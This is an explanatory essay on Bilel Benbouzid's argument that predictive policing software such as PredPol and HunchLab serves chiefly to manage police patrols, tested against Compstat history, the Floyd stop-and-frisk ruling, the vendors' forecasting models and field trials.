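# Bilel Benbouzid's "To predict and to manage": predictive policing software as a tool for managing police

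## The article, its author and the two products it studies

Predictive policing uses statistical forecasts of where and when crime will happen, or of who will commit it, to direct police work. In 2019 the French sociologist Bilel Benbouzid published *To predict and to manage*, an article about American predictive policing software, in the journal *Big Data & Society*. He argues that the software both forecasts crime and regulates the police. When a program marks where a patrol should go, the patrol's superiors can also use it to check that the patrol went and how long it stayed.

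Benbouzid describes a change over time in predictive policing software. Earlier programs helped police officers explore their intuitions. An officer with a hunch about a neighbourhood could test it on a crime map and decide what to make of the result, and so kept control of the machine. Later applications removed that reflection and used forecasts to set the "dosage" of police work, meaning the amount of police time spent in a given area. According to the abstract, governments use the machines to "shape the moral behavior of police", and the programs calculate "equivalence ratios", which are rates for comparing unlike things, such as hours of patrol and crimes avoided. The programs thereby distribute security across a territory by criteria of cost and social justice. The article closes with the developers' response to critics who accuse the software of discrimination. The developers look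 for ways to audit the data it learns from, and to calculate how much stop and frisk (stopping and patting down people on reasonable suspicion) is reasonable for a population.

The thesis given here comes from the article's abstract. The supporting detail comes from other texts by Benbouzid, chiefly a 2018 seminar paper in French, *La police prédictive aux Etats-Unis dans la science, l'administration et le droit*, and a 2016 essay, *Who Benefits from the Crime?*. Those texts deal mainly with PredPol, a product from a start-up in Santa Cruz, California, and HunchLab, its main competitor.

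### Benbouzid and his sources

Benbouzid's profile page at aivancity, a school where he is an affiliate professor, is titled *Dr. Bilel BENBOUZID* and lists a civil engineering degree, alongside urban planning, in 2006 and a doctorate on situational prevention in 2011. Situational prevention addresses a crime's immediate surroundings and likely targets rather than its social causes. Since 2013 he has taught sociology at the University of Paris Est in Marne-la-Vallée and done research at LISIS, a laboratory for the study of science, innovation and society. His interests have since widened to include the regulation of AI.

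Benbouzid's 2015 article, *De la prévention situationnelle au predictive policing*, describes the short step from situational prevention to algorithms. It follows a disagreement between two criminologists, Ken Pease and Tim Hope, who worked together in England in the 1990s on why a small number of victims suffer most offences. Pease concluded that the best way to cut crime was to protect recent victims before the next offence. Hope disputed that reading of the statistics for years, with little effect on policy. Benbouzid was surprised to find that predictive policing had its scholarly origins in this research.

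He also set himself the rule there that a sociologist should keep predictive policing open to discussion without joining the discussion of whether it works. He joined that discussion a year later, in the 2016 essay. He asked David Marsan, the French seismologist whose method PredPol's founders had adapted from earthquakes to crime, to try his algorithm on burglary data from Chicago, and published Marsan's doubts about it. Benbouzid wrote in the essay that PredPol's publicity was "dressing a management tool up in big data's new clothes". The management thesis therefore began as part of an attack on the product's scientific claims, three years before the 2019 article.

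Benbouzid's informants were mostly people close to the software. The seminar paper draws on several interviews with Marsan between 2014 and 2017 and one in July 2016 with Jeremy Heffner, HunchLab's data scientist. For the police side, he relied heavily on Sean Malinowski, a Los Angeles police captain and early user of PredPol, whose words he took from a 2015 talk at a police chiefs' conference. Ordinary patrol officers hardly appear, apart from one in Philadelphia who supplied an anecdote. These sources are good evidence of what designers and commanders wanted the software to do, but much weaker evidence of what happened in the patrol cars.

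### Hot spots, proactive policing and Compstat

A hot spot is a small area where recorded crime concentrates. One study of British survey data from 1992, which Benbouzid treats as the founding work on repeat victims, found that a fifth of residential areas accounted for half of all victimisations in the country. Since the early 1990s, police departments have marked hot spots on heat maps and sent patrols to them. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who spoke at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), traced the practice to environmental criminology, which holds that crime is unevenly spread and follows features of the surroundings. On this view, past records and a place's layout together show where the risk of crime will be high.

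Proactive policing is work that the police begin themselves to prevent crime, such as sending a car to a hot spot before anyone has called. It is harder to supervise than answering calls, because officers on preventive patrol have no particular call to deal with, are out of their superiors' sight and have, as Benbouzid puts it, a good deal of freedom. Their superiors cannot easily tell whether they spent the last hour deterring burglars or sitting idle in a parked car.

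Compstat was the best-known attempt to deal with this. The New York police introduced it in the 1990s as a management system that holds commanders to account for the crime figures in their areas. Crime maps were part of it from the start, but in Benbouzid's account the accountability got more attention than the data. Commanders had to explain their results, and rankings made them compete. This gave departments little control over officers on the street, because a falling burglary rate does not show what any one patrol did, and officers under pressure could falsify the figures. Departments therefore wanted to measure the work itself. New York set quotas for stops, which led to the city's defeat in a constitutional case in 2013.

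William Bratton, who began Compstat in New York and later ran the Los Angeles police, saw the new software as a continuation of Compstat. "What is predictive policing if not Compstat?" he asked in a 2013 publication of the Police Executive Research Forum, which Benbouzid quotes. The remark only partly supports Benbouzid's thesis. Bratton went on to describe better information, with algorithms, real-time crime centres and university partnerships replacing pin maps and basic computers. But Compstat combined data with supervision, and Benbouzid's thesis requires the supervision to have passed into the software as well. Checking that requires looking at the software's screens.

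### What the officer and the commander see

A patrol officer using PredPol sees a map on the car's computer, a tablet or a phone. Red squares, or boxes, mark the places where the software puts the risk of a crime such as burglary, car theft or robbery highest. Ferguson gave the size of each box as 500 feet by 500 feet, about 150 metres a side. The National Academies volume that reports this figure names no products, but the tool it describes has its origin in seismology, which matches PredPol. Some descriptions give 200 metres a side, but Ferguson's figure is preferable because it describes the maps that police departments received. The company advised police to patrol the box or leave a police car in it. It left other tactical decisions to them, which Benbouzid counts among PredPol's selling points.

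The commander's version of the map also shows patrol activity, which PredPol tracks using data from the GPS units in police cars. A box stays red until a patrol has passed through, turns blue after the first visits, and turns green once the police have spent enough time there. The time required depends on the resources available; Benbouzid gives the example of 5% of an officer's working day. A sector commander can thus see from a desk which parts of the day's preventive work remain undone. Ferguson, who has no stake in Benbouzid's thesis, also said that the tool could track and report the time officers spent in a target area.

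It is less clear how many departments had the full display. In the 2015 talk, Malinowski said that Los Angeles had locators in all its patrol vehicles but was still testing electronic fences around the boxes, and he described a meter showing police time in each box as a future feature. The colours could not have changed automatically in a department without trackers in its cars. Benbouzid's description is best read as an account of the product on offer, and some early users had more of it working than others.

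HunchLab also gave officers a phone application. In the seminar paper, Benbouzid invents a scene based on the Philadelphia officer's anecdote. Two officers in an unmarked car follow a van through a well-off suburb on a winter evening. They suspect that its occupants are burglars but have no legal ground to stop them. One officer opens HunchLab and finds that the evening's burglary forecasts lie along the van's route. Benbouzid uses the scene to ask whether this makes the suspicion reasonable in law. Ferguson's talk describes a "patrol management system" that is almost certainly HunchLab. It combined past crimes with the season, the day of the week, holidays and sporting events to produce colour-coded zones, showed officers which crimes to expect in each, and suggested ways to respond.

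Commanders using HunchLab were mainly interested in the settings screen. Before the software could rank places, someone had to give each type of crime a severity weight, a number for how much it counts relative to other types, and HunchLab offered several ways to set this weight. PredPol's display, by contrast, is mostly used to check whether the patrol turned up.

The philosophers Purves and Jenkins (2023) note in *A Machine Learning Evaluation Framework for Place-based Algorithmic Patrol Management* that a record of where patrols spent their shift can also help a department answer residents who complain of too much or too little policing. The same log can help sergeants check on subordinates and residents check on their police, but the department decides which of them gets to use it.

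### From two rivals to one vendor

PredPol began in 2010, when two entrepreneurs, Caleb Baskin and Ryan Coonerty, took a business proposal to George Mohler, an applied mathematician, and Jeffrey Brantingham, an archaeologist of Palaeolithic China whose parents had pioneered the geography of crime. Public money had paid for the research. Private investors put $1.3 million into the company in 2012, the year it was created, and a venture capital round raised another $2.4 million in 2014. Mohler and Brantingham both held shares.

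The way the company sold PredPol fits the management thesis fairly well. Benbouzid reports that its marketers approached the heads of police forces and bypassed the crime analysts, who were best placed to judge a forecast. New customers could get 60% off if they agreed to promote the software, according to a contract with the police of Modesto, California, that a journalist leaked. The crime-forecasting systems that researchers had built for American police since the 1990s needed staff to maintain servers and databases and to interpret the results. PredPol was easy to run because it ran on the company's own machines and its output was a red square.

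*Crime prediction software promised to be free of biases* (The Markup, 2021) gives the best count of PredPol's users. The Markup's reporters downloaded the company's forecasts from an unprotected storage site. After removing trial periods and short contracts, they had 5.9 million predictions for 38 law enforcement agencies over nearly three years. PredPol had at least that many users, since the count leaves out agencies with less than six months of data. Purves and Jenkins quote the company's claim, on its website, that its software helped to protect about one in 30 Americans. By 2021 PredPol had lost its most famous customer, the Los Angeles police.

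In March 2021 PredPol renamed itself Geolitica. Its managers explained the change in a notice on a local site, Santa Cruz Works' *Geolitica*, writing that customers had helped them realise that "our greatest value was not on the 'predictive' side of the business". They said the value lay in accountability and transparency, and that Geolitica was "really about patrol operations management". The notice, which appeared two years after Benbouzid's article, plainly supports his argument, but it should be read with some caution. Purves and Jenkins observe that "predictive policing" had become a term of abuse. A company under attack for its predictions therefore had good reason to say that it was selling something else.

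In the autumn of 2023, news came that the renamed company, Geolitica, would cease operations at the end of the year and that SoundThinking, another police technology company, had hired its engineers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that wants cities to ban predictive policing tools, wrote that SoundThinking had reportedly bought the whole company. The Markup's *Predictive policing software terrible at predicting crimes* (2023) reports that one department's contract set the subscription at $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for the next.

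SoundThinking already owned HunchLab, which it had bought in 2018, when it was called ShotSpotter and its main business was detecting gunfire with microphones. It sold the software first as ShotSpotter Missions, later as ShotSpotter Connect, and by 2023 as ResourceRouter. Each new name had a little less to do with hunches about crime and more to do with dispatching patrols.

ResourceRouter is still on the market. In a February 2026 release, its vendor, SoundThinking (2026), lists it among its products as software that "directs patrol and community anti-violence resources" and does not mention forecasting. In *SSTI SHAREHOLDER ALERT* (2026), a notice to investors dated 29 September, the law firm Ademi LLP asked whether the price of a proposed takeover of SoundThinking by Transom Capital Group was fair to shareholders. Transom's lawyers at Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) describe it as a middle-market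 private equity firm.

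## Benbouzid's view: the software manages police patrols

In the seminar paper, Benbouzid observes that the police manage their own activity, never crime itself, and hope that this activity affects crime. Commanders cannot watch preventive patrols, so they need another way to check that officers did what they were sent to do. By Benbouzid's account, New York's police tried result targets under Compstat and then quotas for stops. The targets invited cheating and the quotas ended in a lost court case. Measuring patrol time offered commanders a replacement.

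### Targets and quotas in New York

Benbouzid relies on John Eterno, a retired New York police captain, and his co-author Eli Silverman for the claim that Compstat encouraged false figures. In 2008 they surveyed retired senior officers about whether the system had created pressure to misreport crime. The police commissioner later appointed a committee to examine the figures, and its 2013 report supported the researchers' concerns. Eterno and Silverman also surveyed retired officers about stops, and the federal judge Shira Scheindlin (2013) used those results in the *Floyd liability opinion*. In a 2012 survey of retirees of all ranks, 9% of those who had left by 1994, the year Compstat began, reported high pressure to increase stops, compared with 35% of those who retired after 2002.

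A stop quota sets a minimum number of stops for each officer. It gave supervisors direct control over patrol work, which a burglary rate could not, because a sergeant can count an officer's stop forms at the end of the month. The best account of how such quotas worked comes from the trial in *Floyd v. City of New York*, a case brought by black and Hispanic people stopped by the police. Three officers had secretly recorded their supervisors. In one Bronx precinct, patrol officers had to produce "20 and 1", meaning twenty summonses and one arrest a month. A Brooklyn sergeant told officers that filling in a stop form "keeps the hounds off", meaning the superiors who watched the numbers. Recorded stops rose from about 97,000 in 2002 to about 686,000 in 2011, while reported crime fell.

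The trial evidence blurs Benbouzid's distinction between Compstat's result targets and the quotas. The chief who chaired Compstat meetings questioned commanders about low stop numbers, and the number of forms a unit completed counted in its evaluation. New York was therefore already measuring police activity inside Compstat. This undermines the sequence but strengthens the premise behind it, that managers wanted to count the work itself. The city's own policing expert, James Stewart, likewise testified that a department has to count activities because officers may otherwise turn up in uniform and spend the shift on random patrol.

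### What the Floyd ruling decided

Benbouzid writes that a New York State court found the heavy use of stop and frisk unconstitutional in 2013, and that quotas had become illegal. But the case, Floyd v. City of New York, was in federal court. On 12 August 2013 Judge Scheindlin held the city liable for violating the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches and seizures, because officers had stopped and frisked people without reasonable suspicion. She also held it liable for violating the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by targeting black and Hispanic people. She found that at least 200,000 of the 4.4 million stops between January 2004 and June 2012 had lacked reasonable suspicion.

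Quotas were evidence in the case. Scheindlin reasoned that pressure for numbers, without matching pressure to keep stops lawful, was "a predictable formula for producing unjustified stops". She did not hold that numerical targets were unconstitutional in themselves. In the *Floyd remedy opinion* (2013), issued the same day, she wrote that performance goals for stops "may be appropriate" once the police had an effective system to ensure that the stops were constitutional.

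The New York State Senate's bill *NY S02956* (2010), which became law on 30 August 2010, extended a ban on penalising officers for missing traffic quotas to cover other summonses, arrests and stops. The amended section of the labour law, the New York State Senate's *Discrimination against employees for failure to meet certain ticket quotas*, defines a quota as a specific number of these within a set period. The police department responded in October 2011 by ordering managers to set "performance goals" for proactive work. Officers who kept falling short risked transfer or discipline. A deputy commissioner testified that such a goal could be a certain number of stops, and Scheindlin found it "difficult to see any difference" between that and a quota. So although punishing officers for missing a quota was already unlawful in New York by 2013, the department still put much of the same pressure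 on them through performance goals.

Benbouzid reports that stops fell by 97% between 2011 and 2016. The ruling cannot account for all of this, because the fall began before it. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Stop and frisk'* gives annual totals of 685,724 for 2011 and 533,042 for 2012, a drop of 22% in the year before Scheindlin ruled. According to the ACLU's *Stop and Frisks Plummeted Under New York Mayor Bill de Blasio*, public pressure had already forced the previous mayor, Michael Bloomberg, to start cutting back. The ruling also met an early obstacle, a stay order of 31 October 2013. Michael Cardozo, the city's chief lawyer, refers to it in a filing in *Floyd v. City of New York* that asks the appeals court to go further and cancel both of Scheindlin's orders.

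The recorded totals are also too low, since officers do not always file a form. Denerstein (2026), in the *Twenty-Eighth Report of the Independent Monitor*, found that officers had filed no report for 31% of the stops in an audit covering early 2025. The decline did not last either. New York Focus' *NYPD Stop-and-Frisks Soared in 2024* (2025) reports a low of 8,947 stops in 2021, and the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) gives 25,386 for 2024.

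The dates also weaken the claim that the software filled a gap left by the quotas. PredPol was founded in California in 2012, a year before the ruling, and the ruling bound only New York City. Benbouzid links predictive policing to stop and frisk mainly by their purpose. He quotes a definition of stop and frisk as a way to catch offenders in the act and make future offences less likely, and finds it very close to the usual definition of predictive policing. This similarity makes it plausible that police chiefs who wanted proactive work and could no longer rely on stops would find the software attractive, but it does not establish that any department replaced one with the other.

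### Dosage

The Los Angeles police had trouble measuring the dosage of patrol time, as Malinowski explained in his 2015 talk. At first, officers logged their own time. Malinowski thought the logs were fairly reliable as long as commanders treated officers as collaborators, but he said officers began to over-report once a commander ordered them to spend time in a box or face consequences. The Compstat figures had the same weakness. The department next had officers press a button on the car's computer when they entered a box, and then moved to automatic vehicle locators. About 100 of its 1,500 cars also had telematics, which gave more exact positions.

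GPS tracking changed what counted as police work. In a test in the Foothill area, the GPS appeared to be recording time when officers did not know they were in a box, such as when they stopped at a traffic light on the way to a call. Malinowski was happy to count those minutes, because a would-be burglar who sees a police car does not know why it is there. By the same reasoning, an officer who parks in a box and does nothing for half an hour has delivered the full dose of patrol time. Because the tracker measures only where the car is, it avoids the old problem of telling a diligent patrol from an idle one.

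PredPol's display turns this measurement into a task for the shift, with boxes that change from red to blue to green. In Benbouzid's example, officers must spend 5% of their working time in the boxes, which is 30 minutes of a ten-hour shift. The company's founders arrived at that percentage in their own trials. It appeals to managers because it leaves the other nine and a half hours for calls and other work.

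Malinowski also put the best weekly dosage at 70 to 100 hours. This must be the total for all the boxes in a police area, since a car that spent 100 hours a week in a single box would be there 60% of the time. If every shift contributed half an hour, a commander would need 140 to 200 shifts a week, or 20 to 29 a day. In Topanga, another part of the city, police tried about 200 hours. Malinowski said more time was always better, but each extra hour reduced crime by less than the one before. The best number of hours therefore depends on what else the officers could have done with the time, which crime figures for the boxes don't measure.

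Benbouzid describes the change from quotas to dosage as a shift from saturating an area with stops to optimising patrols, and as a way of absorbing the criticism of Compstat. In legal terms, he is right that dosage gives control without quotas. New York's definition of a quota covers tickets, arrests and stops but not minutes, and an officer needs reasonable suspicion to stop a pedestrian but no legal ground to park on a public street. In the ordinary sense of the word, half an hour per shift is still a quota. It also doesn't limit how many people officers stop while they are in the box. For that, a department would need a separate measure, such as the hassle rate, which is the share of innocent people in a population whom the police stop.

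### How the software sets priorities

A commander also has to decide which crimes deserve the time. PredPol supplied departments with a standard accounting formula for return on investment:

return on investment = (gains − cost) / cost

The gains are the costs of the crimes that patrols prevent, which the company calculated using estimates by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, of what different crimes cost. Suppose a year of patrols in boxes costs $50,000 and the department credits them with preventing crimes that would have cost $80,000. The return is (80,000 − 50,000) / 50,000, or 0.6, a net gain of 60 cents per dollar spent. The weak point is the $80,000, since nobody can observe a burglary that did not happen. Benbouzid sees the formula as a way of ranking priorities and calls the result a "productivist" police. But one figure for the return on a department's spending does not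 tell a patrol which box to visit first, and is better suited to defending the purchase before a city council.

HunchLab's severity weights do affect the ranking directly. Heffner, its data scientist, described to Benbouzid four places a department could get them:

- The department could choose the weights itself. HunchLab advised against this and preferred an outside assessment of severity.
- It could use published estimates of the cost of crime. These combine many kinds of harm in one number and express the forecasts in dollars, but they exist only for major types of crime.
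- It could use sentencing guidelines, which cover every distinct offence. The software would then direct patrols so as to prevent the crimes that carry the most prison time.
- It could hold a public process, in which a group of residents and other interested people learned what the weights do and then set them. HunchLab favoured this, and one department had agreed to try it.

Heffner anticipated an objection to using the sentencing guidelines as weights, which is that drug offences probably carry longer sentences than their harm warrants. He answered that the inflated numbers are appropriate because the aim is to spare people those sentences by preventing the offences. This works if patrols deter drug dealing, but if they instead find it and make arrests, the weights send officers to the places where they will produce the longest sentences.

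An invented example shows the effect of the weights. Suppose the software expects the following numbers of crimes in two places during one shift, and scores each place by multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results.

| | Expected burglaries | Expected robberies | Score with equal weights | Score if a robbery counts as eight burglaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place A | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
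| Place B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.37 |

With the same forecast, the patrol goes to A under equal weights and to B under the heavier weight for robbery. B moves ahead of A when a robbery counts as more than five burglaries, so whoever sets the weight decides which neighbourhood gets the patrol. Benbouzid arranges HunchLab's four options by who holds that power, from police administrators, through economists and the courts, to the public. He contrasts HunchLab with PredPol, which in his view treats the police as a business producing security.

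When nobody chooses the weights, the most frequent and most predictable recorded crimes take priority, as Daniel Marciniak points out in *Infrastructure shortcuts*, a study of the companies that supply this software. A British police planner he interviewed liked the idea of ranking work by the Cambridge Harm Index, which weights crimes by the length of sentence they attract. During the interview, the planner realised that such a score would leave out the urgency of an incident, residents' perceptions of crime and their confidence in the police. Another officer said that "everybody has a different view" of what policing is for. Marciniak worries that vendors and police managers settle that question between themselves, in software that the public cannot inspect.

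### What vendors and officers report

Marciniak's study is the best independent check on Benbouzid's thesis. He interviewed 18 police analysts and planners from eleven British and three American forces, interviewed 12 employees of five predictive policing companies, and visited six security trade shows. He adopts Benbouzid's view, from the 2019 article, that prediction turns into a management problem, but his interviews are new evidence, and several of them support that view.

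The companies use GPS in the devices that display the maps to record officers' movements and the time they spend in predicted areas. In some places this avoided opposition from police unions, which had resisted trackers in the cars. Officers can also report what they did in an area, and senior officers receive the results as charts. One product manager described the aim as giving agencies "better tools to manage their patrols". Both PredPol and HunchLab, under their later names, let senior officers assign areas by hand. This is the strongest support for Benbouzid's view, because the software can show whether a patrol went to an assigned area even when no forecast was used to choose it.

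Marciniak's interviewees also explained why the products developed this way. One product manager recalled that an early version offered forecasts, maps of past crimes and zones of likely repeat burglaries, all taken from the academic literature, but did not make clear how a department should use them together. A software developer thought the company could publish its prediction algorithm without harming its market position. The developer considered the "plumbing" the hard part: connecting to each department's records, keeping the servers running and delivering the maps.

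The change in vocabulary is weaker evidence. Purves and Jenkins call these products "place-based algorithmic patrol management" systems, and PredPol's managers used similar language when they renamed the company, but they all had a reason to avoid the term "predictive policing" because of its bad reputation. Purves and Jenkins also list the benefits that vendors advertise, with better allocation of patrols first and the monitoring of officers last, and they attribute monitoring only to some systems.

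*Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher, 2019) reports on a randomised experiment in Philadelphia in which some patrol cars, marked and unmarked, had orders to cover predicted squares. Researchers rode along and talked to the officers. Many of the officers' complaints were that the forecasts had the wrong place or time. Others were about the assignment itself. Some officers feared that staying in a square would keep them from helping colleagues in danger, or that the rest of the shift would think they were not taking their share of calls. These fears make sense only if the squares restricted where officers could go, so they support the claim that the software manages patrols. But officers still used their own judgement when they compared the squares with what they knew of the district, and a few said the predictions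 had deepened that knowledge.

British research has similar findings. Sandhu and Fussey (2020), in *The 'uberization of policing'?*, studied police organisations that were designing and testing prediction software. Many officers understood how errors and biases in the data could spoil a forecast and were sceptical of it, but only a few were reluctant to use the software. Marciniak describes a less successful trial in West Yorkshire, where the maps sometimes failed to update and few officers used them. A sergeant there explained that when nothing happens on a patrol, people find it hard to see that they are doing a good job. A dosage meter would at least have given them something to show for the shift, although it would not have measured whether they had prevented anything.

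Vendors responded to this scepticism by giving officers some choice, hoping to win them over. One product manager told Marciniak that the software now offers a few boxes instead of one, with several tactics to choose from in each, so that officers feel they have "some agency". Vendors also moved the boxes around so that officers would see some places they already suspected and some they did not. The choice is narrow, since the software draws up the options and the GPS records the visit. Even so, officers kept judging the forecasts, so the argument in *To predict and to manage* that newer applications remove officers' reflection is too strong as a description of patrol work.

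The companies' customers also complicate the thesis. In the 2016 essay Benbouzid wrote that police forces care less about predicting crime than about simplifying the management of their own activity. People who sold the software gave Marciniak a different account. A product specialist and a software developer hoped that the tracking data could help identify officers under severe stress, and so prevent mistakes and shootings, but departments showed little interest in such uses. A product manager said that the departments' focus "tends to be on crime reduction". Commanders who bought the software wanted control over patrols because they believed that a patrol in the right box would prevent crime.

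## The developers' view: the software forecasts and prevents crime

PredPol's developers claimed that their software could predict where crime was about to happen better than a police analyst could, and that patrols sent there would prevent some of it. The claim starts from the well-documented pattern that burglars often return to a house they have burgled, or try the neighbours, because they know the area and there may be more to steal. In *Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime* (2011), the statistical article behind the product, Mohler, Short and colleagues looked at pairs of burglaries within 200 metres of each other in the San Fernando Valley in Los Angeles. Gaps of a few days between the two burglaries were much more common than if burglaries happened at random.

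### The model borrowed from earthquakes

Earthquakes cluster in a similar way, since one shock sets off others nearby. The developers adapted a formula that seismologists use for aftershocks:

λ(x, y, t) = μ(x, y) + Σ g(x − xᵢ, y − yᵢ, t − tᵢ)

Here λ is the expected rate of crime at map position (x, y) at time t. The background rate, μ, is the lasting risk of the place itself, which is high on a street of easily entered houses even if none has been burgled lately. The triggering term, g, is the extra risk that an earlier crime at position (xᵢ, yᵢ) and time tᵢ adds to its surroundings. This extra risk generally shrinks with distance and time, and the Σ adds it up over all earlier crimes.

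Police records don't show which burglaries were "aftershocks", so the computer has to estimate which ones were. It starts with a rough guess of μ and g and uses it to calculate probabilities for each burglary. The probability that the burglary belonged to the background is μ divided by λ, and the probability that a particular earlier burglary triggered it is the earlier burglary's g divided by λ. The computer then uses these probabilities to improve its estimates of μ and g, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. For 5,376 burglaries from 2004 and 2005, this procedure estimated that earlier burglaries triggered 13.1%. About 63% of those were repeats at the same house.

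In their field trials, the developers used a simpler version that gives each box its own background rate. Each crime raises the risk only in the box where it happened, by an amount that decays steadily. In an invented example, a box has a background rate of 0.020 burglaries a day, each burglary triggers 0.1 more on average, and the extra risk fades by about 10% a day. The day after a burglary, the box's rate is 0.029. A month later, it is almost back to 0.020. Another box with a background rate of 0.030 and no recent burglary ranks higher on both days. When triggering is this weak, a recent crime changes the ranking only among boxes whose background rates are already close.

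The 2011 article also compared the model's forecasts for each day of 2005 with those of a hot spot map built to follow recent crimes. When each flagged a tenth of the area, 660 of the 2,627 burglaries fell inside the model's flagged areas and 547 inside the map's. The developers attributed the difference to the model's background rate, a measure of long-term risk that the map lacked. That explanation does not fit well with PredPol's slogan, "More Than a Hotspot Tool", because an ordinary hot spot map of past crimes also shows long-term risk.

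### Marsan's test and Mohler's reply

Because PredPol kept its code secret, Benbouzid asked Marsan, the seismologist, to run the test on Chicago burglaries. In Marsan's best model, triggering explained only 1.7% of events. He doubted that such a model could outperform a simple hot spot map. He was more concerned that the burglaries of 2015 differed from those of 2014 in where and when they happened, because the method uses past burglaries to predict future ones. He suggested that burglars might have changed their habits, and that they might also do so in response to police patrols that follow such forecasts.

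Marsan's data only partly matched those of PredPol's researchers, although Benbouzid writes that they were the same. Benslimane (2014), in *Étude critique d'un système d'analyse prédictive appliqué à la criminalité*, examined the researchers' published Chicago study, which covered homicides and gun crimes. Marsan used the same city's burglary records. He therefore tested whether the method suits another type of crime, and his result does not contradict the study's figures.

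In *Values and Consequences in Predictive Machine Evaluation* (2019), Benbouzid prints the reply that George Mohler emailed to Marsan in September 2015. Mohler had seen the triggering share vary from 0 to 50% between cities and types of crime. Marsan's 1.7% and the 13.1% from Los Angeles both fall within that range, but so would almost any plausible result, and a department can't tell beforehand whether the triggering term will be useful. Mohler also thought that Marsan's model, with more than 30 parameters, might be overfitting, or learning chance patterns in the data that won't recur. He agreed that a simpler model could perform better in some cases and called the separation of contagion from outside changes "a somewhat open problem".

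Overfitting could explain a poor forecast for 2015, but not the difference between the two years, because Marsan also found that difference without fitting a model, by measuring average distances between pairs of burglaries. Mohler's remedy was to let the background rate change over time, though in the 2011 article a single factor raises or lowers the rate everywhere at once. This can represent a busy season for burglary, but not burglars moving to another part of the city. The version in the field trials recalculated each box's background rate every day from the previous 365 days of records, so it could slowly follow such a move.

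The share of crimes triggered by earlier ones is also hard to measure. A street with bad locks will have repeated burglaries even if none leads to another, and a model with no data on locks may wrongly count the later ones as triggered by the earlier ones. *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates* (2017) warns that this kind of error may have affected earlier published results and remains a problem whenever relevant features of a place are missing from the data.

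Benbouzid interprets the exchange as showing that the two men wanted different things from a model. Marsan wanted accuracy, meaning a model that fits a coherent account of how one event leads to another. Seeing that two years differed, he would have asked the Chicago police what had changed. The developers wanted precision, by which Benbouzid means a better prediction score than rival algorithms. He links this to the consequences of a failed forecast. A false earthquake warning can empty a city, whereas a wrong box wastes a few minutes of a patrol's time. Malinowski, the Los Angeles captain, said in a 2013 interview, "If honestly done, there are no bad predictions in crime control."

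The developers' test is reasonable for a police department, because a box is useful if it marks where a burglary would have happened, whether or not anyone understands why. But the score means little unless the model is compared with a good alternative. Benslimane ranked squares of Chicago by their past homicides and gun crimes, updated the count daily, and compared the result with Mohler's published model. On a scale where 0.5 is random and 1 is perfect, the simple ranking scored 0.559 and the model 0.557, with an uncertainty of 0.01. Although Benslimane had to read the model's results off a printed graph, this is the most direct comparison with an ordinary hot spot map, and the developers' model did no better by their own standard.

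### The trials in Los Angeles and Kent

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) provide the developers' best evidence in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*. They compared the software with police crime analysts, who chose the same number of boxes by their usual methods. To measure forecasting alone, they counted crimes in boxes that patrols had not received. The figures below are the percentages of crimes that fell inside 20 boxes per shift.

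| Police area | Software | Analyst | Random boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The software predicted between 1.4 and 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance in any of the three areas. In Southwest, 97% of the software's boxes were in the same place the next day and 62% were still there a month later. Only 27% of the analyst's boxes stayed in place overnight, because Los Angeles analysts followed the latest crimes. The software probably did better largely because it disregarded much of the recent crime data, which gives less support to the earthquake analogy. The researchers also compared the software with hot spot maps of the past three and seven days, which it easily outperformed, but not with a map of the past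 year, the period from which it drew its data.

To measure prevention, the developers ran a field trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. On each of 510 days, a random draw determined whether patrols got maps with boxes chosen by the software or by the analyst. The two kinds of map looked identical, and neither officers nor commanders knew of the difference. The target crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

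Mohler and colleagues estimated that patrols guided by the software reduced crime by 7.4% at the average patrol time, or 4.3 crimes per division per week. They found no significant effect for patrols guided by analysts. However, the difference between the two could easily be due to chance, so the results don't show that only the software's patrols prevent crime. Per 1,000 minutes of patrol, the estimated reduction was 0.98 crimes for the software (standard error 0.43) and 0.47 for the analysts (standard error 0.51). The difference is 0.51, with a standard error of about 0.67.

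The 7.4% figure comes from comparing days with more patrol time in the boxes to days with less, not from the random draw. Officers went to the boxes when other work allowed, and they had less free time on days with many crimes. Patrol time and crime would then move in opposite directions even if the patrols prevented nothing.

A simpler comparison is between crime counts on the days randomly assigned to the software and those assigned to the analysts. In Foothill there were 346 target crimes on the 62 software days and 347 on the 62 analyst days. In North Hollywood the daily averages were 8.7 on software days and 8.9 on analyst days. The developers estimated the software's advantage over the analysts at only about 0.3 crimes per division per day, which is too small to show up reliably in a trial of this length. The similar counts therefore do not refute their claim that the software prevents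 crime, but they do show how much that claim depends on the patrol-time calculation.

Benbouzid writes that PredPol's studies found patrols twice as efficient when they spent as little as 5% of their time in the software's boxes. The published trials do not report this result. They did not compare 5% with any other share of a shift, and they recorded an average of 31 minutes per box per day from all patrols combined. The doubling resembles the ratio between the two estimated reductions, 0.98 and 0.47, but the difference between those estimates could be due to chance.

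Mohler and Brantingham disclosed that they had co-founded PredPol, and three other authors sat on its advisory board. The remaining two worked for the police forces in the trials. CEBCP rates the work "Very Rigorous" and "Effective" in *Micro Places*, part of its catalogue of policing research. "Very Rigorous" is fair for the accuracy test and the random choice of maps, but "Effective" overstates the evidence on prevention.

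### Three ways of using HunchLab in Philadelphia

HunchLab's software used data on household incomes, vacant housing, and nearby schools and bus stops, as well as past crimes and the calendar. To forecast crime, it built hundreds of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) tested what police should do with such forecasts. None of the researchers had a financial interest in the product.

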